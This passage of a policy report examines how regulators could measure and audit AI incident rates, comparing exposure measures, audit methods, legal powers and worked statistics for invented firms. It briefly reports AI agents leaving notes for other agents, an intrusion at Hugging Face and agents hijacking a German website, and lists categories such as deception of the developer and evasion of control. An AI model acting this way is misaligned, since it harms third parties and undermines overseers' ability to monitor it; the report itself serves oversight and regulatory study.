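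The auditor should also sample customers' invoices and trace them back to the log, because sampling the log itself can reveal false entries but not missing ones. Omitting use raises a developer's incident rate, but it can also hide an incident. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue came from customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms. Use by such customers belongs in the denominator even if the developer later closes their accounts, because incidents they cause belong in the numerator.

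Privacy limits what auditors can read. Sidhu and colleagues warn that keeping logs of user data raises privacy concerns even when companies replace names with codes. An auditor can reduce these concerns by running a counting program inside the developer's systems and taking away only the totals. If the developer has deleted the text under a customer's contract, the auditor may have only the recorded token count and the invoice.

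#### Recounting tokens

An auditor who has the text and the developer's tokenizer can't always confirm a reported token count, because the same text can correspond to more than one sequence of tokens. A model could produce the word "incident" as one token or as the two tokens "inc" and "ident", and a customer reading the word can't tell which. A developer that charges by the token could therefore report the longer sequence when the model produced the shorter one.

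*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) proposes a statistical test for over-reported token counts. An auditor sends requests to a provider and checks whether the reported counts are consistently higher than the model should produce. In experiments with several open models, the test detected dishonest providers within about 70 answers, with less than a 5 percent chance of falsely accusing an honest one.

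Reasoning tokens are harder to check because customers pay for text they can't see. *CoIn* (Sun et al., 2025) has the provider create a digital fingerprint for each hidden token and commit to the full set. An auditor then inspects a selection, checking the number of tokens and whether their content relates to the question and answer. The second check is meant to catch providers that pad the count with meaningless text. The method detected inflated counts up to 94.7 percent of the time.

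Auditors may also need to establish which model produced an answer, since SB 53 requires reports only for frontier models. A developer could lower its incident rate by recording a small model's traffic as a frontier model's. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) checks an answer by rerunning the model the developer says it used, with the same random seed, and comparing the tokens. Hardware causes tiny numerical differences, so the two runs rarely match perfectly, and the method measures whether the mismatch is larger than those differences would cause. It detected a heavily compressed version of a model almost perfectly within 300 output tokens.

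That approach requires the auditor to run the developer's secret model. Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, addresses this with cryptography. The developer first commits to a set of weights without revealing them, and can then prove that an answer came from those weights. According to Sacra, Anthropic describes FlashProve as intermediate research and has no plans to deploy it.

These methods verify the tokens in an answer or the model that produced it, but not whether anyone wanted the answer. A developer could have its own software ask a frontier model millions of harmless questions, and each answer would pass every test while lowering the company's incident rate. Checking that use is genuine still requires evidence about customers and payments.

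### Why internal agent-hours are the hardest to check

A customer's bill can provide independent evidence of how long its agents ran. Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents service charges $0.08 per active session-hour, plus token charges. A customer that paid $8,000 in session charges bought 100,000 active session-hours, and both Anthropic and the customer have a record of it.

Figures on the agents a developer runs in its own research are the hardest for outsiders to check. The developer starts each run, records its length and decides whether to keep the record. No customer pays for the run, so an auditor has no invoice from a second party to compare with the record. These figures are also the best fit for the Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's four incidents, because the agents involved were all in testing.

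An auditor might try to estimate internal use by subtracting training and customers' use from the developer's total compute, but the result would be very uncertain. Suppose the total is 1,000 million chip-hours and customers used 700 million, each give or take 5 percent, while training used 200 million, give or take 10 percent. Internal use is then 100 million chip-hours, give or take about 64 million if the errors are independent. Converting chip-hours to agent-hours would add further error.

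Better evidence of exposure comes from systems built for other purposes. The software that assigns jobs to chips records when each run began and ended. Tools record the commands they receive, and network equipment records connections to outside systems. If a developer reported 500,000 agent-hours but its tools had received commands during only 200,000 of them, the auditor would ask what the agents were doing in the other 300,000.

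All these records still belong to the developer. A regulator could make them harder to alter without detection by requiring the developer to deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's logs with an outside body. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the contents, but any later change to the logs would produce a different fingerprint. This wouldn't expose a log that was false or incomplete when the developer made it.

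### Two investigations with limited access

Access to records helps only if the investigator can choose which ones to examine. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face intrusion with OpenAI's permission. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to activity from 26 June to 13 July 2026, although the company had detected irregular activity in May.

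Those 18 days include the intrusion. But an agent left the first known note for other agents on 12 May, so the investigators could examine only 18 of the 63 days from that note to the end of their window. They could not use the earlier records to find out how many agents came across such notes in May and most of June, or whether any of them caused a different incident.

The dates an investigation covers can matter as much as its quality. Reuters later linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. An investigation of late June and July would not have covered it. An analyst who divided the incidents found in that window by all of OpenAI's agent-hours since May would therefore underestimate the incident rate.

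The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. The report could describe what agents did in the records it covered, but because of these exclusions a regulator couldn't use it to judge the detection share (the proportion of similar incidents OpenAI would normally notice).

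In an October 2026 review, METR tentatively agreed with Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But it also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its risk report, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

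A new estimate of the share of incidents a developer notices can change its estimated incident rate even when the usage figure is exact. Suppose a developer reports all ten incidents it notices. If public evidence suggests that it notices 80 percent of incidents, the best estimate of the total is 12.5. If private examples lower the estimated share to 50 percent, the total rises to 20. Checking the usage figure would not have corrected the first estimate, so an auditor who checks usage should also see examples of incidents that monitoring missed.

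The two cases also suggest what an access agreement should contain. A regulator, not the developer, should set the period the agreement covers, and that period should begin before the first known warning sign. The auditor should be able to select records at random, see what the developer has removed from its public reports, and publish a description of anything it was not allowed to examine.

### Legal powers to obtain usage figures

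#### The European Union

The European Commission has the broadest powers. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it may ask the provider of a general-purpose model for any information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. If a company ignores a formal request or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, the Commission may fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

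The Commission would have to explain why it needs a usage figure. It could argue that it can't judge whether a company has properly assessed its models' risks, or reported all its serious incidents, without knowing how much people use the models. The Act also gives it a more specific reason, because Annex XIII lists the number of registered business users and end-users among the criteria for deciding that a model poses systemic risk. Under the same annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users there.

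The DSA provides a second way to check figures for ChatGPT. The Commission can require OpenAI to explain how it calculated its monthly recipients and to provide supporting data. Annual independent audits will cover the company's duties under the DSA, including its duty to publish the count. Neither the Commission's power nor the audits clearly cover business customers on the API or agents inside the company.

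#### California

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also bans large frontier developers from misleading anyone about whether they are following their published safety frameworks. AGORA's copy of the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

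This ban doesn't cover every false usage figure. A company that exaggerated its weekly users in an advertisement would probably not violate it. The state would have a stronger case if the company used the same figure to claim that its models caused fewer catastrophic incidents per user than a competitor's, because the statement would then be about catastrophic risk. The state would still have to show that the error was material and that the exception did not apply.

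SB 53 also refers to external verifiability, but for the narrower purpose of defining which companies and models the law covers. Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must aim for definitions that "are verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". This requirement would apply to usage figures only if the department proposed a definition based on usage, such as a minimum number of users.

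Under SB 53, a developer that removes information from a document it has to publish must keep the original for five years, which could help an investigator recover a removed figure. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack, and an investigation of that kind could also seek internal logs that SB 53 doesn't require companies to submit.

SB 53 does not require outside audits. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required them every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, under which companies disclose evidence and public bodies check their claims. However, the law does not require companies to disclose usage figures, and it gives no auditor the task of checking them.

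#### Illinois and federal securities law

Audit duties under Illinois' SB 315 begin on 1 January 2028. An audit could cover usage figures if a developer's safety framework relied on them, for example by promising to monitor a certain share of its agents' work. If the framework never mentioned usage, the auditor might have no reason to check it. To bring exposure measures into the audit, the developer could include them in its framework or the state could specify them in the audit requirements.

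The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can ask Anthropic for more information before the company's share sale, and Strauss and O'Reilly urge it to do so. The SEC would be asking in order to protect investors, so it would have less reason to request figures for unpaid use or internal agent-hours. But a token count in a securities filing would give safety regulators a figure that Anthropic had good reason to get right.

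### How the six measures rank

The ranking gives most weight to evidence that the developer doesn't control, and then to how well an auditor with access to records could check the figure. It applies mainly to use by customers and the public. Internal use is hard to check under any of these measures, so agent-hours come last even though some customers' agent-hours appear on invoices.

| Rank | Measure | Without the developer's help | With access to records | Main weakness |
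|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Active users | Fair: surveys, panels and some EU counts | Good: account and login records | Accounts are not always people |
| 2 | API customers | Limited: counts in securities filings | Good: contracts, invoices and payments | Cloud companies and resellers may hold the customer records |
| 3 | Tokens | Poor: router data and prices give only rough clues | Good for paid use: invoices and recounts | Free and internal use have no matching bill |
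| 4 | Queries | Poor: panels estimate shares more easily than totals | Fair: samples of request logs | Subscriptions do not charge by the message |
| 5 | Deployed compute | Fair for total chips, poor for the share running models | Fair: cloud invoices and job records | The developer decides which work to label as training |
| 6 | Agent-hours | Very poor: almost no public evidence | Fair for billed sessions, poor for internal runs | Internal runs leave no customer record |

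## Matching measures to incidents and working a comparison

An analyst should choose an exposure measure separately for each category of incident. The table gives the best measure for each legal category and a fallback for when that figure is missing or nobody can check it. Fallbacks matter most for agent-hours, which suit several categories but are the hardest of the six measures for outsiders to verify. "States" means California, New York and Illinois.

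| Incident category | Best measure | Fallback | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| States: weight theft causing death or injury | None of the six; use model-years | Number of frontier models, released or not | Thieves can take weights that nobody is using |
| States: catastrophic harm through weapons assistance | Queries flagged by one common classifier | Active users | One answer can give the help, though some users split their requests |
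| States: catastrophic harm through unsupervised crime or evasion of control | Agent-hours of connected agents | Runs by connected agents | An agent needs time and outside access to do this |
| States: loss of control causing death or injury | Agent-hours without human checks | Tokens used by agents | Opportunities grow while an agent acts alone |
| States: deception of the developer | Internal agent-hours, leaving out exempt evaluations | Internal agent runs | The developer's controls and monitoring apply most directly to agents it runs itself |
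| EU: death or serious harm to health | Active users who discuss the relevant subject | All active users | Harm can build up over many conversations |
| EU: disruption of critical infrastructure | API customers that let a model change their operational systems | Customers' agent-hours | The harm depends on how an organisation set up the model |
| EU: infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | None of the six; use decisions about people | API customers that use models for such decisions | One customer may make ten decisions and another ten million |
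| EU: serious harm to property or the environment | Agent-hours of connected agents | API customers | An agent with outside access can do the damage directly |
| EU Code: serious cybersecurity breach | Agent-hours if an agent broke in, model-years if someone stole weights | Agent runs | Different activities lead to different breaches |

Neither tokens nor deployed compute is the best measure for any category. Tokens are a reasonable fallback if the developer can count agents' tokens separately, and deployed compute is mainly useful for checking other figures.

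Some incident categories need more than one measure. A death could follow months of conversation with a chatbot or a single error by a hospital's software, and the number of chatbot users is irrelevant to the hospital's error. The analyst should first sort reports by the activity that led to the incident, then choose a measure for each group.

### Where none of the six fits

The six measures also fit poorly when someone deliberately uses a model to attack others, as they do for weight theft and decisions about people. The opportunities to count are then attempted attacks, which attackers don't announce. Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms and declined to give a trend. In their data, confirmed breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose by about 40 percent. They thought the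 fall was probably noise, and they had no figure for attempted attacks.

An analyst without a denominator can still compare the types of incident each company has. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for automated vehicles with the mix for human drivers. The method can include every company that files crash reports, even those that publish no mileage. It shows where a company's problems are concentrated, but not whether it has more of them than its competitors.

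### Three firms in an invented year

Suppose three developers report these figures for the same year. Users are average weekly users, and each report concerns a separate incident.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users, millions | 1,000 | 50 | 100 |
| Tokens, trillions | 400 | 300 | 500 |
| Agent-hours, millions | 20 | 60 | 10 |
| Incident reports | 6 | 4 | 0 |

B's rate is about 13 times A's per user, nearly equal to A's per token, and less than a quarter of A's per agent-hour. The last column gives the 95 percent interval for the ratio, assuming the exposure figures are exact.

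| Measure | A's rate | B's rate | B's rate ÷ A's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per 100 million users | 0.6 | 8 | 13.3 | 2.8–56 |
| Per 100 trillion tokens | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.89 | 0.18–3.7 |
| Per 10 million agent-hours | 3 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.05–0.94 |

The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance, because the interval for the per-user ratio lies entirely above 1 and the interval for the per-agent-hour ratio lies entirely below it. The ranking flips because A has far more users and B runs far more agents. The similar rates per token don't resolve the ranking either, because B's true rate per token could be anywhere from about a fifth of A's to nearly four times as high.

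To resolve the conflict, the analyst has to know what each report was about. Suppose A reported five incidents of harm to chatbot users and one involving an agent, while B reported one incident of harm to a chatbot user and three involving agents. The analyst can then use one denominator for the chatbot incidents and another for the agent incidents.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot incidents per 100 million users | 0.5 | 2 |
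| Agent incidents per 10 million agent-hours | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two firms now have the same rate of agent incidents. B's chatbot rate is four times A's but is based on a single report. If the firms' true rates per user were equal, B would still have at least one of the six chatbot reports about a quarter of the time. Most of the original 13-fold gap came from dividing B's agent incidents by its small number of users.

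#### Is Firm C's silence suspicious?

To judge whether C's lack of reports is surprising, the analyst can apply the combined rate of A and B to C's token count. A and B filed 10 reports for 700 trillion tokens, so at that rate C would have filed about 7.1 for its 500 trillion.

If reports arise independently at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of seeing none is then:

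**chance of no reports = e^(−expected reports)**

Here e is about 2.718.

| Measure | Reports expected from C | Chance of none | Chance of none, allowing for the rough pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 0.95 | 39% | 40% |
| Tokens | 7.1 | 0.08% | 0.5% |
| Agent-hours | 1.25 | 29% | 31% |

The last column shows the chance that all ten reports would come from A and B if the three firms had equal rates. It accounts for ten reports giving only a rough estimate of the combined rate. For tokens, the chance is (700 ÷ 1,200)^10, or about 0.5 percent, which is roughly six times the simple Poisson figure but still very low.

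C's lack of reports therefore looks suspicious only when exposure is measured in tokens. But C processes 50 million tokens for every agent-hour, compared with 20 million at A and 5 million at B, and about 12 times as many tokens per user as A. Much of C's traffic may come from software that sorts documents, which has little chance of causing a reportable incident. If such work accounted for 400 trillion of C's tokens and none of A's or B's, the expected number of reports from C would fall to 1.4 and the chance of none would rise to 24 percent.

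C's lack of reports is also unsurprising when the measures match the incidents. At the combined rates of A and B, C would average 0.57 chatbot reports and 0.5 agent reports, and the chance of having no reports of either kind is about 34 percent. A regulator could reasonably ask what C's customers use so many tokens for, but it would have little basis for accusing C of hiding incidents.

Drug companies already use a similar test to find clinics that report too few adverse events, such as side effects, in clinical trials. *An Open-Source R Package for Detection of Adverse Events Under-Reporting* (Koneswarakantha, Adyanthaya and colleagues, 2024) describes software that repeatedly assigns random patients from the whole trial to a clinic and counts how often those patients would have had as few adverse events as the clinic reported.

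In a simulation of ideal conditions, where a clinic could expect about 100 events, the software detected 98 percent of the clinics that left out half of their events. In simulations based on one company's actual trials, it detected only 49 percent. Such a test would have much less data for an AI developer with an expected count of seven.

The software assumes that every clinic draws on the same pool of patients, just as the test for C assumes that a token carries the same risk at every firm. It also misses some clinics with reporting problems. At 30 percent of the clinics with known problems in another company's trials, patients had more recorded events than average. Similarly, a developer can report a high rate of incidents and still leave many out.

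### When exposure is uncertain by a factor of three

The comparison so far has treated the exposure figures as exact. Mengesha and colleagues express uncertainty with a factor *u*. If an estimate is X, the true value has a 95 percent chance of lying between X ÷ *u* and X × *u*. If *u* is 3, A's 20 million agent-hours could be from about 7 million to 60 million, and B's 60 million could be from 20 million to 180 million.

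The errors are unlikely to be at opposite extremes for both firms. If they are independent and follow the log-normal distribution that Mengesha and colleagues use, the factor for the ratio is:

**u for the ratio = 3^√2 ≈ 4.7**

B's rate per agent-hour was 0.22 times A's. Dividing and multiplying this ratio by 4.7 gives an interval of about 0.05 to 1.05. Including chance variation in the report counts widens it to roughly 0.03 to 1.7. The data still suggest that B has the lower rate, but they no longer rule out the opposite.

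As a rule of thumb, Mengesha and colleagues suggest declining to classify a result if the signal is smaller than the interval that u spans. An interval from a third of an estimate to three times the estimate spans a factor of nine. A's rate per agent-hour is only 4.5 times B's, so the analyst should not rank the firms on this measure. The 13-fold difference per user would pass, but it mixes agent incidents with chatbot incidents, so it isn't the comparison the analyst needs.

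This rule is strict. The 1.7-fold rise in harm in the self-harm case study would fail it, because an uncertainty factor of two spans a fourfold range, yet Mengesha and colleagues still classified the case. The stricter rule better suits a public ranking of named companies because a mistake could damage a firm's reputation. A comparison between firms also lacks the advantage of a trend, in which constant errors cancel out.

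When the rule doesn't allow a ranking, the regulator can still use it to work out how accurate the figures would need to be. The agent-hours comparison would pass if u were about 2.1 or less, because 2.1 squared is about 4.5, so an audit that reduced the uncertainty from a factor of three to a factor of two would be worthwhile. The rates per token differ by only 12 percent, so even a very good audit would not produce a ranking on that measure.

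The same uncertainty weakens the case against C. If its true exposure were a third of its stated token count, its expected number of reports would fall from 7.1 to 2.4, and the chance of it having no reports would rise from 0.08 percent to about 9 percent.

### One index or several rates

When measures disagree, one option is to combine them, as Trout and colleagues did for the whole industry in July 2026. Their usage index has five components: Gemini's monthly users, ChatGPT's weekly users, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens processed, and business spending on model APIs. They divided each series by its 2023 value and averaged the results. They counted spending twice, partly to balance the other four series, which mostly reflect consumer use.

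Usage grew by about 350 percent a year, while incidents grew by about 100 percent. When Trout and colleagues left out one or two series at a time, the ratio of incidents to usage still fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception left out both news reports and lawsuits, so the incident index relied on companies' own enforcement figures, which were very sparse for 2023.

Trout and colleagues caution that three annual figures are too few to establish a statistically significant trend. They add that public attention to AI can increase news reports at the same time as usage, and that companies have reason to keep failures among business customers quiet. The falling ratio also doesn't measure the absolute level of risk or the size of losses. They set out to compare the growth of incidents and usage, not to estimate an incident rate.

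Another weakness of the index is that removing ChatGPT's weekly users raises its 2025 usage figure from 19 to 34 times the 2023 level. If the index were a simple average with these weights, removing one series could raise the figure by at most a quarter. Gaps in the 2023 data and the way the calculation handles them may therefore affect the size of the result more than the description suggests. The direction of the result is more reliable because it stayed the same in nearly every test.

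An index is much less suitable for ranking companies, because the ranking can depend on which firm is used as the baseline. Suppose an analyst sets each of Firm A's three exposure figures to 1. Firm B then scores 0.05 for users, 0.75 for tokens and 3 for agent-hours, an average of 1.27. Dividing reports by the index gives 6 for A and 3.2 for B, so B looks nearly twice as safe. If the analyst instead sets B's figures to 1, A's average is 7.2. The rates become 0.83 for A and 4 for B, so B looks almost five times worse.

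A geometric mean avoids this problem. The analyst multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, which makes B's rate 1.4 times A's whichever firm is the baseline. But the weights are still arbitrary. With equal weights, a firm's agent-hours count as much as its users even when the incident is a chatbot user's death.

Showing several rates side by side keeps the disagreement visible. Readers can see that A and B run different kinds of business and look for the measure that fits the incident they care about. But companies can quote whichever rate makes them look best. A would advertise its rate per user, and B would advertise its rate per agent-hour. A regulator can limit this by naming the main measure for each category before companies file their figures, then publishing the other rates as supporting information.

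### Are there too few reports for any rate?

Incident reports required by law may be too rare to support useful rates. At the August hearing on the OpenAI hack, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that no frontier company met SB 53's reporting thresholds when the law passed, according to Mission Local. The outlet also reports that the law did not cover the later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta.

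The objection is largely right about rankings. If two firms have equal exposure and ten reports between them, a split of eight to two or more uneven would happen by chance about 11 percent of the time. Only a split of nine to one or ten to zero would be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. An analyst would need about 70 reports in total to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a twofold difference in rates. At ten reports a year, that would take seven years, and the models would have changed many times by then.

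However, small counts can reveal very large differences, provided the denominator fits the incidents. They can also put a limit on a firm's rate. If a firm would be expected to file at least three reports at its competitors' rate, the chance of it filing none is 5 percent or less. Without an exposure figure, a regulator can't tell whether the expected number was three or 0.03.

Exposure figures are also worth collecting before there are enough reports to use them. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) warns that information about exposure may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start. A regulator could gather annual figures now and publish only counts, exposure and wide intervals until a ranking becomes possible. If a serious incident occurred in 2029, the regulator would have several years of agent-hours to compare it with.

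### Near misses and voluntary disclosures

Counting near misses would give analysts a much larger numerator. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries formally use near misses to detect hazards, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. As with legal reports, however, the count depends on how hard a firm looks. Suppose two firms each run 10 million agent-hours. The first has 400 near misses and notices 75 percent of them, so it can disclose 300. The second has 600 but notices only 10 percent, so it can disclose only 60 and will look five times safer despite having more near misses. If regulators or customers reward low counts, the more watchful firm has a reason to cut its monitoring.

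Voluntary disclosures have the same bias. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which describes a catalogue of public reports about AI agents, warns that its counts "track who publishes". Companies with mature disclosure programmes become more visible, and one independent research site supplies the most records. The catalogue also counts a coordinated campaign as one record, however many victims it had.

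Health programmes can record far fewer adverse events than actually occur. *Trust but verify: Is there a role for active surveillance* examined records from six male circumcision clinics in Zimbabwe. Over three months, the national health information system recorded only one adverse event from those clinics. When researchers reviewed patients' outcomes prospectively, they found adverse events after an average of 4.62 percent of procedures. They estimated that the six clinics might have missed about 3,000 adverse events in three years.

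One of the six sites recorded zero events on every form. Its records were the most consistent, but this did not show that its patients had no complications. Similarly, a developer whose internal logs, public disclosures and legal reports all show zero incidents could still have had some.

Near misses are therefore better for learning what goes wrong than for ranking companies. To make them more comparable, a regulator could choose a random sample of agent runs at each company and review them all in the same way. The denominator would be the number of runs reviewed, and this comparison would no longer penalise companies for strong monitoring. Companies could still disclose everything else they found, but those cases would not count in the comparison.

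The ratio of near misses to serious incidents can also help show how well a firm detects minor problems. A firm with four serious incidents and 400 near misses probably notices many of its smaller problems. One with four serious incidents and only two near misses may have unusually severe failures, but more likely its monitoring misses the minor ones. The regulator should look into that firm's detection before giving it credit for a low total.

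### Signs that a comparison has gone wrong

Lin and colleagues describe several ways in which accurate compliance data can fail to support a comparison. The recorded event may not represent safety, the exposure may be wrong, the systems may work in different conditions, or companies may capture events differently. Their remedy is to state the claim first and then decide what evidence it needs. For incident reports, an analyst can look for these warning signs:

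- **The ranking changes with the measure.** This usually means that the firms have different mixes of business. The analyst should split the incidents by activity before choosing between the rates.
- **The numerator and denominator cover different activity.** Dividing incidents in internal testing by customer use is an example.
- **One more report would reverse the ranking.** In the invented year, A has the higher rate per token, but a fifth report from B would put B ahead.
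- **The count changes when monitoring or the legal definition changes.** The analyst should apply the old and new rules to the same period before claiming that safety has changed.
- **The latest period looks unusually safe.** Some incidents take months to come to light. Abraham and colleagues estimate these delays from past reports and use them to adjust recent counts.
- **Outsiders found most of a firm's incidents.** The firm may be missing many others that affected nobody outside it, so its incident rate is probably too low.
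- **A firm revises its past figures without fully explaining how.** In *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, Goodall (2023) describes how Tesla changed earlier crash rates after finding double counting and removing crashes below its threshold. The changes fell mainly on driving without active safety features, which surprised Goodall because most drivers keep those features on. When one company supplies both the incidents and the exposure, outsiders need the original figures and the method to judge such a revision.
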